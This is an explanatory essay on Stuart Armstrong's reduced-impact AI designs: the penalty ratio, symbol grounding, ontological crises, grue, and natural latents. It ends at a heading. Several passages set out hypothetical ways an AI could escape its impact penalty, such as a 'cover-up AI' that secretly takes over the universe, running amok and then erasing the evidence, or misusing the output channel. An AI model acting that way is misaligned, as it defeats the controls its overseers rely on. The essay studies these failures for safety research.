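# What reduced-impact AI designs assume about physical understanding and self-reflection

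## What a reduced-impact AI is and what its design assumes

A reduced-impact AI, or low-impact AI, is an artificial agent that carries out a task while leaving the rest of the world much as it would have been without the agent. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a series of designs for such agents between 2012 and 2017. Each design rewards the agent for doing its task and penalizes it for changing anything else. The agent calculates the penalty from its own estimates of how the future will go. This approach spares designers from having to write down everything people value, but it requires them to assume a good deal about what the agent understands of the physical world and its own reasoning.

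### Why a simple goal can turn drastic

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with some tasks one might give an AI: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, cure a particular person's cancer. A weak AI would use ordinary methods, such as improving a factory or testing compounds against tumour cells. A very powerful AI would have more options, and the goals as written do not exclude the bad ones. It could stop spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The paperclip goal is worse, because it requires an AI to take over the Earth's resources, and then those of other planets, if it can make more paperclips that way.

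The problem comes from maximising expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it uses the expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility will choose a plan that disrupts people's lives over one that leaves them alone if the disruptive plan's expected utility is even slightly higher. In 2013, a reader suggested to Armstrong that one could build a different kind of agent. Armstrong's designs keep the maximiser but change what it maximises.

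The usual fix is to add safety clauses to the goal ("and don't kill anyone"), but Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the list has to grow with the AI's power, until it covers imprisonment, unhappiness and the loss of free will. Armstrong had started from a different idea in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post from early 2012. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue knows little about the moves to come but knows who will win. In the same way, he argued, the most informative fact about a future with a superintelligent AI is the AI's goal. Low impact is the opposite case, in which learning that the AI existed, or what its goal was, should tell you very little about how the world went.

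### The task goal and the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's overall utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the task goal, R is the impact penalty, and μ is a weight that sets how much the penalty counts against the task. The task goal has an upper bound. In the 2012 post, for instance, Armstrong imagines a paperclip maker whose utility rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. The penalty has no upper bound.

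The bound on u keeps the agent from accepting large penalties. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 1. A modest plan that scores 0.9 on the task with a penalty of 0.05 totals 0.85. Seizing control of the planet might make success nearly certain and so score 0.9999, but with a penalty of 40, the total is about −39. Doing nothing scores roughly 0. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* pointed out that since the agent can always do nothing, it will never accept a penalty larger than the most it could gain from the task. Without the bound on u, a plan that yielded enough paperclips could outweigh the penalty for any amount of disruption. This example assumes a convenient value of μ, and it is harder to determine whether any value gets useful work out of the agent without also permitting something dangerous.

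Everything else in the design depends on R. To compute it, the agent has to compare a forecast of the world in which it runs with a forecast of the baseline, the world in which it never ran. Each forecast is a conditional probability, written P(A|B), which means the probability of A given that B is true. The two forecasts can never match exactly because, as Armstrong and Levinstein concede, anything an agent does or refrains from doing changes the position of particles throughout the future. R should measure important changes, and the designs differ mainly in how they try to separate those from the rest.

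### The comet and the laser

*Reduced impact AI*, which Armstrong posted in November 2013 with the subtitle "no back channels", develops the idea through one example. A comet is heading for Earth. Governments have jointly built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim the laser, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has the naive goal of saving all humans, can move around, and is not seriously confined. Armstrong wanted a design that would make this AI give the coordinates, do nothing else, and switch itself off.

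Armstrong's test for low impact is whether anyone could later tell that the AI had been there. If the most thorough search of the Earth and the solar system fifty years later found no evidence for or against a person's existence, that person can hardly have changed much. Armstrong needs several components to turn this test into a quantity.

X is the physical event that turns the AI on, perhaps an electron travelling down a wire. The wire is slightly unreliable, so there is a tiny chance that the event fails (¬X) and the AI stays off. This gives "the AI never existed" a definite physical meaning. The AI is also in a closed room, which keeps outsiders from seeing whether it came on but doesn't confine it, since it has the tools to leave. After an hour, the operators overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously.

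S is the future slice, the region of spacetime to search for traces. Armstrong suggests using everything fifty years ahead, in a slice about a metre thick, so that no influence can reach the sixtieth year without passing through it. The relevant information is the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, recorded with some noise.

P, the investigator, is a hypothetical version of the AI's own probability module with almost unlimited time and memory. It studies S and judges whether the AI ever ran. The AI actually runs P′, a bounded version of the same module, to estimate now what P would conclude from evidence that does not exist yet.

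The penalty is then the AI's expectation, calculated with P′, of the ratio

P(S|X) / P(S|¬X)

Suppose the only trace that could survive is a scorch mark on the moon, and that P gives it a probability of one half if the AI had run and one in a hundred if it had not. The ratio of the two probabilities is 50 if the mark is found and about 0.5 if it is not. The AI expects to be on, so it weighs these outcomes equally and gets an average of about 25. The lowest possible average is 1, which the AI reaches by acting so that the mark is just as likely as if it had never run.

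An AI that only minimised this ratio would be, in Armstrong's phrase, "a complicated way of making the AI do absolutely nothing". Adding u does not help with the comet, because saving the planet is about as detectable as an effect can be. Hence the last ingredient, O, the output channel, which is the one route (the wire carrying the coordinates) along which the AI may affect the future. Armstrong has both forecasts take the message on O as given, so that P asks whether S holds any sign of the AI beyond what that message already explains. In simplified form, the AI chooses the action a that maximises

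E′(u|a) − μE′( P(S|X,O) / P(S|¬X,O) | a )

where E′ is the expectation that P′ supplies. If the AI stays off, a noisy gas connected to the wire types out random characters, so that even the correct coordinates have some minute chance of appearing without it.

This leaves the output itself unguarded. A reader pointed out that the AI might aim the laser to shrink the comet and drop the remainder on a city of its choice. Armstrong doubted that an AI trying to save humans would gain from this, but he agreed that the output channel was intrinsically unsafe and claimed only that it was now the one unsafe part. He also said that he had mainly designed an AI without back channels, rather than one with a low overall impact.

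Another reader asked what this added to ordinary boxing, which means physically isolating an AI and monitoring its only output channel. Armstrong replied that it added little for the moment, except that the confinement is epistemic rather than physical. Epistemic confinement relies on the agent's own forecasts, so unlike a physical barrier, it works only if the agent models the right things and models them well.

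### From a request for help to a paper

Armstrong wrote the 2012 post mainly to ask whether anyone knew of mathematical tools that could make the idea rigorous. In its set-up, a "master" AI gets a single action, writing the source code of a "disciple" AI that will go out and act, and a chance event may erase the code as it travels down a wire. He suggested several ways to compare the futures with and without the disciple. One was to group together worlds that agree on a huge number of measurements, from national GDPs to the ticket prices of travelling circuses, and ask whether each group is about equally likely in both cases. Another was to compare only the overall shape of the two probability distributions, and a third was to check whether knowing about the erasure mattered more than knowing other facts. He already said in this post that the AI would need a good ontology (a suitable stock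 of things and states in which to model the world) and the ability to locate the chance event within it. He thought these were much simpler problems than the ones facing other treatments of counterfactuals.

In February 2013, the post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* relied on drastic physical precautions, which Armstrong later described as clouds of antimatter plus a bomb. The November 2013 post, with the comet, dropped these precautions and introduced the future slice and the stronger reasoner. P. Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher at Oxford, then joined him for the paper, which is dated 2015 but went online only in May 2017. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, introduced it as a write-up of the earlier ideas, and the paper presents the 2012 measures alongside the 2013 undetectability test without choosing among them.

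### Physics and position, or morality

A useful statement of the design's assumptions came from an argument in the comments on *Reduced impact AI*. A reader asked why the design should be easier to implement than coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection. The design assumes that we know what a bounded approximation of an ideal algorithm looks like, how the bounded version should reason about the ideal one, and how to refer to arbitrary physical data. The reader said that if we knew all that, implementing CEV would no longer look so hard.

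Armstrong answered that the post assumes an AI that understands physical concepts to some degree, a reflection principle, and an adequate task goal. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), by contrast, needs ways to extract preferences from living people, combine them, and extrapolate them, as well as a mechanism for catching errors. He said that nobody had any of these even in principle. CEV requires solving moral problems and tying the solutions to reality, whereas "reduced impact requires that we solve physics and position."

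Armstrong's three assumptions require more than their short wording suggests. Physical understanding here means that the AI can pick out X, the wire and the slice S from everything else it models, and keep doing so as its theories improve. The article *Low impact* gives an example of failure in which a penalty on the movement of atoms drops to zero once the AI decides that there are no atoms, only quarks. Armstrong accepted that the whole method fails if the symbols do not refer properly. He defended the assumption in relative terms, saying that a decent grasp of physics was the least unlikely ontology to assume.

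The reflection principle is the assumption that P′ can sensibly estimate what P would answer, even though it cannot look up P's answers. For example, P′ might judge that P would be less uncertain than P′ is about some question.

In his reply, Armstrong mentions the adequate goal only in brackets, as a condition on the designers. He told another reader he was assuming that people could already program some useful goal into an AI, though not safely. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a difficulty with this when Armstrong announced the paper. If engineers have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid (the paper's version of the comet), they can give the calculation to a safe mathematical oracle and don't need a reduced-impact agent. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, a goal such as "the correct x coordinate" may be dangerous, because the AI could satisfy it through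 some mechanism nobody intended. So the goal may not be adequate in exactly the cases where the design would be useful.

The reader's case in the exchange over CEV is stronger than it first looks. CEV belongs to a family of approaches that *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. An AI with such a goal must estimate the result of a process it cannot run, much as P′ does about P, and it must connect that process to actual people, which again requires referring to physical things. The reduced-impact design presupposes both abilities. Some of the rest of the problem had also been explored by 2013. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued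 it without restrictions. However, he did not think it an adequate solution to the control problem, and a precise specification can still be wrong.

In Armstrong's favour, the question P has to answer in his design has a definite answer, since X either happened or did not. No comparable fact settles how to weigh one person's wishes against another's, or which changes of mind count as reflection and which as corruption. A better understanding of physics and better self-prediction would help an AI carry out a procedure for CEV once somebody had chosen one. They would not obviously be enough to choose the procedure, unless the idealised people could choose it themselves. The two sides would have to argue roughly about whether those people could.

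It is less clear that reduced impact avoids the need for morality, and Armstrong himself came to doubt it. His later post *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs, three of which turn on coloured lights while the fourth starts a nuclear war. He argues that a purely formal definition cannot distinguish that output from the others, so a definition of impact has to capture something of human values. The comet design faces a version of this problem. It exempts whatever passes through O, so someone has to decide beforehand which messages are tolerable, and they cannot decide that from physics alone. One of the measures in the 2015 paper also draws on values explicitly, by checking whether the AI's presence makes a difference to a large set of utility functions meant to include everything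 humans may care about. This still requires much less than CEV, because nobody has to combine those values or decide who is right.

Armstrong also considered what happens when the designers get something wrong. Replying to a worry about how much noise to put in S, he said that the default error was for P′ to conclude that P would detect the AI whatever it did. The AI would then give up on the task and just keep its penalty as low as it could. A reader objected that an error in either direction could be catastrophic, because too much noise could let the AI take over the world undetected, while too little would put the ratio far from 1 whatever the AI did, so that minimising it might no longer mean reducing impact. Armstrong answered that the design was not so sensitive, since fifty years would hide what the AI did in its room even with minimal noise, and an AI expanding across the universe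 would be easy to detect even with a lot of it. This exchange concerns only the noise, but if most of the designers' other errors also left the AI idle, there would be a case for trying reduced impact before CEV even if it were no easier to build.

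## Pointing the agent to a wire, a box and a slice of the future

Solving "physics and position" involves several tasks, because the symbols in Armstrong's penalty stand for different sorts of things. X is a single event at one place and time. The box, the closed room that holds the AI, is an ordinary object with an inside and an outside. O is a physical channel, and the formula also uses the message sent along it. S is a region of spacetime that the AI will never observe. The designers have to tie each symbol to the right part of the agent's world model and keep it tied correctly when the model changes.

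### What each symbol has to pick out

Defining S takes the most physics. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a February 2013 post, Armstrong imagined an experiment in which a bomb destroys the box after one hour, and he wanted the penalty to cover everything from about two hours onward. One way to define that region uses the time on a clock at rest beside the box. Another includes every point reachable from the start of the experiment along a geodesic with more than two hours of proper time. A geodesic is the path of a freely coasting object, and proper time is what a clock carried along the path would record. The second definition doesn't favour any particular observer's clock, but it uses general relativity, so the agent's model needs something that plays the role of proper time.

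The two definitions give different results for anything that moves fast. Suppose the slice is fifty years in the future and the AI launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light. The probe enters the slice after fifty years if time is measured by the clock beside the box. But the probe's own clock runs about seven times slower, so it enters the proper-time slice only after some 354 years on Earth, when it is about 350 light years away. A reader asked whether the AI could use this effect to put off the penalty indefinitely. Armstrong replied that a point belongs to the region if some geodesic of the required length reaches it, whatever path the AI actually took. If a probe circled at high speed and came home, the Earth would still be inside the region, even though the probe had hardly aged.

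Attaching a symbol to the wrong thing can be dangerous. If the agent ties X to a signal in some unconnected wire, then knowing whether X happened gives no information about the AI. The forecasts P(S|X) and P(S|¬X) are then equal whatever the AI does, so the penalty ratio stays at its minimum of 1 and the AI could take over the solar system without penalty. Choosing a slice of the future that the AI's influence can't reach has the same effect. So does defining the channel O so broadly that every trace of the AI counts as part of the message. All of these errors would leave the AI unrestrained, whereas Armstrong expected errors in the noise to leave it idle.

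The penalty may fail even if the agent's concept of X is nearly correct. Armstrong and Levinstein want the switch to work almost every time, so suppose it fails once in a million, and the agent mistakes one in a thousand of the worlds where the AI ran for worlds where it did not. The ¬X group then contains about a thousand misclassified worlds for every correctly classified one. If the misclassified worlds are typical of those where the AI ran, the forecast "without the AI" describes almost entirely worlds where it ran. In the earlier example of the scorch mark on the moon, the expected penalty would drop from about 25 to almost exactly 1.

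The 2015 paper's measure based on billions of variables depends less on defining each variable correctly. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that one could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the output of a particular wire, and in worlds without an exchange, the noise on that wire would still sort worlds into groups. However, this measure also compares X with ¬X, so it needs the right switch event as much as the others do.

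### Why good physics is not enough

Two stories from the comments on the February 2013 post help separate two demands on the agent, predicting accurately and having the concepts its trainers intended. In one, a paperclip maker that doesn't know general relativity piles up so many clips that they collapse into a black hole. This AI knows what a paperclip is but has made a bad prediction. In the other, an AI learns about paperclips where everything is metal, so its concept covers only their shape. Once outside, it discovers it can freeze lake water into clips, learns that heat melts things, and puts out the sun. Its predictions are accurate, but its symbol for paperclips never referred to what the trainers meant.

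The second story illustrates symbol grounding, the problem of getting a symbol inside a system to refer to the intended thing outside it. Better prediction doesn't automatically solve this problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) explain in *Natural Latents*, with reference to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. An agent could therefore forecast everything that happens in the room even if no part of its model corresponds to "the signal crossed the wire".

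A symbol that refers correctly must also keep doing so if the agent's theory of the world later changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace the classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The agent can still predict what will happen, but its goal no longer determines which outcomes to pursue. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

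An agent can avoid such a crisis if its goal refers only to its own sensory inputs, since those stay the same when the theory changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values in its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Armstrong's AI couldn't use such a goal anyway, because it has no sensory input from fifty years ahead.

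### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc works with small, fully specified worlds, in which the agent's model has a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the new state. A matrix T for each action describes the moves, and a matrix A describes the signals. The programmers defined the goal u on the states of the agent's old model (subscript 0), but the agent now has a new model (subscript 1) that it considers more accurate. Both models have the same possible actions and signals.

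De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from the new states back to the old ones. To value a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and uses its utility. The map can be probabilistic. If a new state corresponds half to one old state and half to another, its value is the average of theirs. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly match them state for state.

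To find φ, he also introduces a map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse) and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take action a there, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for a directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree on the signals. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. As he describes the criterion, the agent picks φ and ψ to minimise

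Σ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where each sum runs over the actions.

De Blanc tested this on a single example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which makes small improvements to the maps until it can find no more, and kept the best of ten runs. The resulting φ sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It sends the new second square to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the desired result.

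The right end was an easy goal to carry over because a signal identifies it. If the goal had been the old third square, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The interior squares all look alike, so the map can distinguish them only by the pattern of moves. When de Blanc mapped an interior square from the old model to the new one and back, it returned to itself with a probability of about 0.85. That is accurate enough for navigating a corridor, but X needs far more precision if the AI almost always comes on.

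De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models of this kind and is computationally intractable for large ones. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the new model divides time differently, or when the world is continuous. The quantum temperature example has at least the last of these problems, and he did not work it out. He imagined that programmers would write the goal for one comprehensible model and have it translated to a family of alternatives before switching the agent on. This covers only theories in that family, and the designers of a superintelligent AI can't be sure that it includes the true one.

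### From atoms to quarks

A penalty can undergo an ontological crisis just as a goal can. In the earlier example, the penalty on atoms dropped to zero once the AI's model of the world contained only quarks. One possible repair is to define a distance between outcomes for every model the agent might adopt. The distance would track whatever the model is made of, whether atoms or quarks. It should also work in cruder models, so that the designers could observe the low-impact behaviour while the AI was still weak.

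A crude version of this repair could fail in the opposite way. In quantum mechanics, any action may lead to a state that does not overlap with the one inaction would have led to. If the distance depends only on whether states overlap, every action gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses. The AI might behave well during training, when its model is simple, and lose all restraint once it understands more. To avoid this, someone has to solve a large part of the original problem again by writing a language that covers possible laws of physics, including ones nobody has thought of, and gives a sensible distance in each.

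Armstrong's ratio has the advantage of not depending on what the contents of S are made of. If a new theory describes the same contents in other terms without losing information, the ratio stays the same. His version does add noise to the positions and velocities of particles, so that part would need to be translated into the new theory's terms, as would X, O and the boundary of S.

### The argument of 2013

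In his February 2013 post, Armstrong explicitly assumed that the AI would ground its physical concepts properly and deal with ontological crises. After a reader objected that the AI might create a copy of the universe outside the region covered by the penalty and turn the copy into paperclips, he added that the AI would have to obey the laws of physics as we understand them. In the post, the utility function u reaches its maximum with one paperclip, but the AI still has some motive to make more because, as Armstrong acknowledged, a second clip makes it more certain that it has really built one.

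The reader objected that the added assumption referred only to the laws "as we know them now". The AI might find a way to build a wormhole or an Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical device for travelling faster than light by distorting space. More generally, it would look for any discrepancy between the region where results count toward its goal and the region where damage counts toward its penalty. Armstrong accepted that his approach fails if the AI can break physics as we understand it, but said this was true of every design, since even a friendly AI isn't safe if it can break our definitions. Another reader thought this understated the risk, because hardly anyone expects arithmetic to turn out inconsistent, whereas our current physics seems quite likely to be wrong.

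A commenter on *Reduced impact AI*, the later post with the comet, suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one resetting its surroundings to the state it calculates they would have had without it. Whether this would work depends on the physics. On current physics it would be very hard, because the AI couldn't catch up with light that left the Earth in the early years. The slice would still contain evidence unless the AI had hidden its activities from the start. If the AI could travel faster than light, it could go after that evidence.

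Yudkowsky didn't think surprising physics had to be a disaster for every design. He wrote that he wouldn't start hurting people if he discovered that he could violate the laws of physics, and asked why a friendly AI should. Armstrong was more worried about what the AI would do if it realised that its definition of "human" was flawed. One answer in the thread was that the definition should be computational. If a human is a certain kind of computation, new physics may reveal other processes that carry it out, but the AI has no reason to become confused about what a human is. People don't think of what they want as arrangements of particles, so an AI's goal shouldn't be written that way either.

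Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's values had come from evolution, a messy process that can give good results even when nobody has specified the problem properly. Designed goals rest on formal descriptions, and if the premises of the description change, the values change too. Yudkowsky objected that evolution is not at all robust, because it fails to reproduce the content of goals and breaks down in unfamiliar environments. Armstrong maintained that it was still less brittle than formal logic or ordinary programming. He added that if someone found a way to make a friendly AI's goals survive a change of ontology, he would expect it to work for reduced impact too.

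The computational answer works better for some of the design's symbols than for others. A designer can define P′ abstractly, by what it computes, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining it as "the output of that box over there", which someone could physically alter. A designer might also define X this way, for example as "this program starts to run". The future slice, S, isn't a computation, so the answer doesn't help define it.

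### Grue

The agent's concepts may fit every case so far and still go wrong in new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that any emerald nobody examines before that time is blue.

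Armstrong and Levinstein run into this problem when they try to get useful work from two low-impact AIs, one supplying the laser's x-coordinate and the other its y-coordinate. Each AI's goals cover only worlds where the other is off, and in those worlds the laser would miss, so supplying one coordinate has little impact. This fails if the AIs can walk around and see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest that each AI could learn general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", for the case where the other is off, and then extend them to the case where it is on. They use X to mean that the other AI is switched on. The problem is that a concept they call C, "if ¬X, nothing happens, if X, a nuclear war starts", describes low impact perfectly when the other AI is off.

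C looks artificial because it joins two unrelated conditions, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such concepts. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a similar two-part definition to explain "green". *Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) connects Goodman's puzzle with people's innate flair for natural kinds, a flair that an AI may not share.

*Grue, bleen and natural categories* considers whether the available evidence could distinguish green from grue. We can tell that an object is currently green without knowing the time, but we can't tell that it is currently grue. C fails this test too, since nobody can tell whether a peaceful world satisfies it without knowing whether X happened. But the result of the test depends on the world we live in. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, describes a planet whose green suns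 are always visible, while a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green until the blue sun rises and then glow blue, so "grue" is a good concept on that planet. A rule against every concept that changes with X would exclude some that the AI needs.

The same difficulty affects the wire. The designers can check the agent's concept of X only in cases they can arrange, and infinitely many concepts agree on all of those cases but differ elsewhere. More testing rules out some of these concepts, but it can't single out one without some assumption about which concepts the agent finds natural. Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes this as extending a concept sensibly, such as "mass" when one learns that special relativity is true. Even that case has more than one answer, because physicists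 have used "mass" both for a quantity that increases with speed and for one that does not, and the two agree at everyday speeds.

### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell approach the problem from the other end, and ask when one agent can be sure that a concept of its own also exists, in some form, in another agent's model. Their agents observe the same two parts of the world, here D₁ and D₂. Each explains them with latent variables, which are quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to make sense of what it does observe. The theorem assumes that

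- both agents assign the same probabilities to D₁ and D₂ (agreement on observables);
- each agent's latent accounts for everything that D₁ and D₂ have in common, so that they are independent once the latent is known (mediation).

On these assumptions, one agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the other agent's, whichever latent the other uses, if and only if its own latent can also be worked out from D₁ alone and from D₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call this extra condition redundancy. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

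*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example in which Alice draws some green and purple lines at random and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two pictures share only the green lines, which can be recovered from either picture. Temperature is similar. It can be worked out from any moderately large chunk of a gas in equilibrium, and once it is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was about temperature. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they share, the old concept can be recovered from the new model.

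To prove this, let Λ be the other agent's latent and Λ′ the redundant one. Any information D₁ and D₂ share must pass through Λ. Each of them determines Λ′, so they share the information in Λ′, and Λ must determine it too. In symbols, H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(D₁;D₂|Λ) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ once Λ is known, and I is the information D₁ and D₂ still share at that point. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee, because the other agent could use D₁ or D₂ itself as its latent, and the concept would have to be recoverable from either.

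The result tolerates some error in mediation and redundancy. However, the online version of *Natural Latents* says that it is not always robust when the agents only approximately agree on the observables, although another version of the theorem partly avoids this problem. The authors also withdrew a claim that would have extended the result to a looser kind of natural latent, after finding a fatal flaw in the proof. A superintelligent AI and its designers are more likely to agree approximately than exactly, since the AI should predict better than they do.

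In Armstrong's design, the message on O is a good candidate for the theorem to cover. Each stretch of the wire carries the same message, and the remaining electrical noise in one stretch should be nearly independent of the noise in another. The theorem probably covers the wire itself too, since observations from different angles or at different times all reveal it.

X is harder. While the AI is running, its processor and power supply both show that the switch worked, so X is redundant inside the room. That is enough for the first half of the argument, provided the AI's model fully explains what the processor and the power supply have in common. But the design is meant to leave no trace of X in the future slice, so the better it works, the fewer places anyone could recover X from.

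The rarity of a switch failure is another obstacle. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with two batches of a thousand coin flips, where the theorem leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the translated concept (a fair coin flip has one bit). If the switch fails once in a million, the total uncertainty about X is only about 0.00002 bits, so a guarantee of 0.12 bits would hold even for a latent that had nothing to do with X. The approximation would have to be thousands of times better to be useful here.

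The theorem doesn't apply to S in the same way, because S is not a latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and a slice of spacetime is one such division. If the AI replaced spacetime with something more fundamental, the designers would have to explain what "fifty years from now" meant in the new theory before they could use the theorem.

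## Why the agent must not predict too well

Even an agent that correctly identifies the switch event and the future slice must still separate harmless work from disaster. This is hard because every act physically changes almost everything that comes after it. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong notes that if a plant in his back garden were a different species, it would disturb the particles around it differently, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would be in different positions. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a case in which lifting a finger disturbs the air, the altered weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a child with different genes is born.

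A commenter on the 2012 post suggested starting with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. An AI would control a 5-by-5 block, and its impact would be the number of squares on the board that end up different. One reply pointed out that the Game of Life is not reversible. Two different boards can turn into the same board one step later, so an effect can disappear completely. In our world, Armstrong's designs rely on chaos instead. In a chaotic process, tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome. An effect that enters such a process still exists, but an agent with imperfect measurements can't tell what it is.

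This only helps if the penalty compares forecasts rather than outcomes. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten coasts, and turning on the AI affects which one. If the agent can't predict the coast in either case, it gives each coast a probability of 0.1 with or without the AI, so the difference is zero. Armstrong warned against estimating the difference between the two futures directly. An agent that did so would calculate that the hurricane probably hits a different coast, and would count this as a large impact even though it couldn't predict which coast would be hit.

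Armstrong and Levinstein treat a close election in the same way. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't want the breakfast to count as high impact, since many other small things could have changed the result. But it would count as high impact if the AI could predict how the voter would react to apricots. The penalty on harmless work is therefore small only while the agent can't predict most of the work's effects.

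### The master, the disciple and the bomb

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong turned this limitation into a design. A box contains a master AI and a disciple AI, as in the 2012 post. The designers want to control the motivation of the master, which can still do nothing but write the disciple's source code. The disciple starts switched off, but it will have machinery and tools, and could easily leave the box and spread across the universe. The experiment then goes as follows:

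- The master writes the code and stores it.
- After 30 minutes, a random process gives X = 1 or X = 0 with equal probability. If X = 1, the code goes into the disciple, which turns on unless the code is empty. If X = 0, nothing happens.
- After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclips.
- The penalty covers the future from about two hours onward.

A large mass of chaotically moving antimatter gas surrounds the box to erase small effects. Armstrong assumed that the gas would not confine the disciple. To work out how a paperclip in the box affected the later world, an agent would have to solve the gas's chaotic equations exactly, and Armstrong assumed that the AI "can't unravel chaos". This inability also helps with the random bit, because the master must be unable to predict X.

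The penalty adds up how much the bit changes the probability of each possible future f:

R = Σ |P(f | X=1) − P(f | X=0)|

Armstrong left the weights in this sum open. If the weights are all equal, R is 0 when the bit makes no difference to the forecast and 2 when the two forecasts have no possible future in common.

The task goal u is 1 if the disciple builds at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. An empty program scores 0 and has no penalty. A program that builds a clip or two and then stops scores close to 1, and its penalty is exactly 0 if the master can't trace any effects through the explosion and the gas. A program that takes over the universe to make sure it has built a clip scores very slightly higher, but the master can foresee that the future will look very different, so the penalty R should be high.

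Suppose the master is smarter than its designers expected. Let μ be 10, and let the modest program have a 99% chance of building its clip. Its total is 0.99 when R is 0. If the master can predict enough of the aftermath to raise R to 0.05, the total drops to 0.49, and if R reaches 0.1, it drops to −0.01. A takeover with R near 2 would score about −19. The empty program still scores 0, so the master writes that instead. Armstrong considered this a great security feature, though the designers still have to choose μ so that an AI of the expected intelligence will do something.

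In the comments, Armstrong argued that ignorance wouldn't let a takeover go unpenalized either. To plan one, the master must foresee that running its disciple will change the world, so its two forecasts differ and it incurs the penalty. One reader countered with a "cover-up AI", which builds the paperclip and then carefully takes over the universe so that nobody ever finds out about either. Armstrong replied that the AI itself would know the difference. The reader answered that the AI could accept a known difference if R came out below 1. A stronger penalty would make the cover-up less likely, but might also rule out the paperclip. If f describes the whole future, the cover-up looks very hard, because an AI that controls the universe can hardly expect the same future as if it had never run. The cover-up becomes easier if the penalty covers only selected features of the world.

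Another commenter noticed a gap that doesn't depend on the AI hiding its impact. R may be low even when the AI is taking a small chance of a huge impact, because R depends on how much probability moves, regardless of whether it moves to a nuclear war or to a slightly different traffic jam. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise changes nothing, it moves a millionth of the probability from one set of futures to another. R is then 0.000002, and with μ at 10 the penalty is only 0.00002. The master would accept that risk to raise its chance of making a clip from 99% to 99.1%.

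The design also produces nothing useful. A reader pointed out that even news of the AI's paperclip might encourage further AI research and so change the future. To avoid this, the disciple might disable sensors or wait until the last few seconds to make its clip. Armstrong clarified that nobody would observe the AIs and that the bomb would destroy the clip, and he postponed the problem of getting useful work from the system.

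### Twenty billion questions

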